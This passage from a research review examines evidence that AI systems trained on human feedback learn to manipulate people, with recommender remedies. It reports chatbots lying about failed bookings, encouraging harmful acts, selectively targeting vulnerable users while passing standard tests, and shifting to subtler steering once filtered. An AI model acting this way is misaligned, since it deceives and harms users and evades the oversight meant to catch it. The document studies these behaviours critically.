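The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round participants could invest up to 20 units, which the experimenters tripled before the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary was trained to maximise its own earnings and tested on 209 people. It returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise the players' earnings and tested on 155 people, significantly reduced the gap between them.

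Steering depended on having a good model of the person. In the first task, an adversary trained against the human imitation got its preferred choice from that imitation 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues also set every adversary's target, so their study shows that learned steering can work on people, but not that a system would steer them without being told to.

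### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models provide newer evidence on the second claim. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The chatbot was almost entirely well behaved at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

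In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In the case closest to Russell's, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this last setup unrealistic.

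Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot also learned to recognise them from their background and target them, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in that model.

Russell's argument suggests that training over longer periods should make this worse. In exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence against the incentive. But the chatbot was mainly exploiting weaknesses users already had, and most of its harmful behaviour needed little foresight because users rewarded it almost immediately.

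Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each contest, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the model learned from the winner. The table shows results for the version that also learned to predict the audience's comments. A gain of zero means the model won half its contests against its untrained self.

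| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The absolute increases were small, and success and deception didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama did better on social media while producing less disinformation.

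The abstract makes the link look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. Its election figures come from two different models.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Training on simulated customers made the descriptions more persuasive to real people, but the test doesn't show that false claims were the reason. Each audience made a single choice, so the study is little evidence of whether a system would learn to change people's preferences over time.

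Results from tests of finished models are also hard to generalize. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The models' ranking by manipulation in one environment hardly predicted their ranking in another (average correlation 0.055). A chatbot that behaves well in a negotiation test may still manipulate the users whose feedback trained it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how prone a model is to manipulate from how well manipulation works, in experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The laboratory tasks with trained adversaries provide evidence only about how well manipulation works.

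### Evidence from live services

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a heart emoji, which users do for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, using these predictions as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, users were randomly assigned to one of three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the predictions and by 28% with a larger one. The base rate was 0.1%, so the 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests.

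People often send a heart when they end a conversation. When Han and colleagues gave hearts too much weight in training a chatbot, it added needless closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned to create the situation in which people tend to send hearts. This is a fairly trivial kind of unrequested influence, and it can happen without any change in what users want. The researchers didn't measure whether users' preferences changed, and they trained on an immediate reaction. Slower signals, such as whether people keep using the service, were much harder to predict.

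Better simulators of users could make longer-term training easier. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a platform's engagement logs to train a language model that predicts how a user will respond to the next item, including likes, shares and comments. The model then stands in for users during reinforcement learning. Because the logs cover only items that people were shown, the model may misjudge their reactions to a very different feed.

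The third claim is hard to test from the outside for recommenders. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause unwanted preference changes in practice. An audit might find that a platform's user base becomes more extreme over time, but this can happen without anyone changing their mind. If a platform starts with 500 moderates and 500 partisans and 400 of the moderates leave, the share of partisans rises from 50% to 83%.

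A field study that finds no effect can be equally hard to interpret. If researchers change people's feeds for a few weeks and those people's opinions stay the same, the feed may have no influence, or its influence may take years to appear or may have happened before the study began. A more direct test would randomly assign new users to a short-sighted or a long-horizon recommender and follow both groups, including users who leave. A difference in preferences between the groups would show that the longer horizon had changed what people want.

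### Scoring recommendations by unchanged tastes

One remedy is to calculate a system's reward as if its recommendations hadn't changed anyone's tastes. The system still earns reward for showing people items they like, but it gains nothing extra by changing what they like. In the earlier example, a user with their original tastes would click on only 40% of the political stories. The feed therefore scores 0.4 per visit after the user's tastes change, instead of 0.8, and steering never beats the 0.5 it could get otherwise.

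This removes a reason for the system to change people without rewarding it for keeping them as they are. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer this to rewarding stability, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. A robot rewarded for keeping its partner's strategy stable has an incentive to prevent change.

The designers have to decide what counts as unchanged. A user's tastes on the first day are a simple baseline, but people's tastes also change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, the tastes that users would develop if they saw random recommendations. Their recommender maximises

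engagement + value by initial tastes + value by natural tastes,

where "natural" refers to the second baseline. The table compares recommenders trained with and without the two extra terms, using the simulation's true model of its users.

| Measure | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, with extra terms | Long-horizon, with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
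| Value by initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

With the extra terms, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would probably matter to a platform that earns money from engagement.

This version weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't remove it, because it still rewards engagement under the changed tastes. In the invented example, steering the user would score 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 per visit once their tastes had changed, against 1.5 for leaving them alone. The feed would lose 0.9 over the first three visits and then gain 0.1 on each later one, so steering would still have the higher total score from the thirteenth visit.

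The baselines also have to come from a model, since nobody can observe the tastes a person would have had with a different feed. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the true user model with one learned from past choices, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's estimated total on the three measures was 8.91, while its true total was 6.33. The penalised recommender still scored higher under the learned model, but a designer who used that model to check a recommender before release would have underestimated the harm.

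The remedy can also block changes that people would welcome. Someone who comes to love jazz through a feed might have skipped most of the recordings before their tastes changed. A system scored by their original tastes therefore has no more reason to encourage that change than to encourage a taste for angry political stories.
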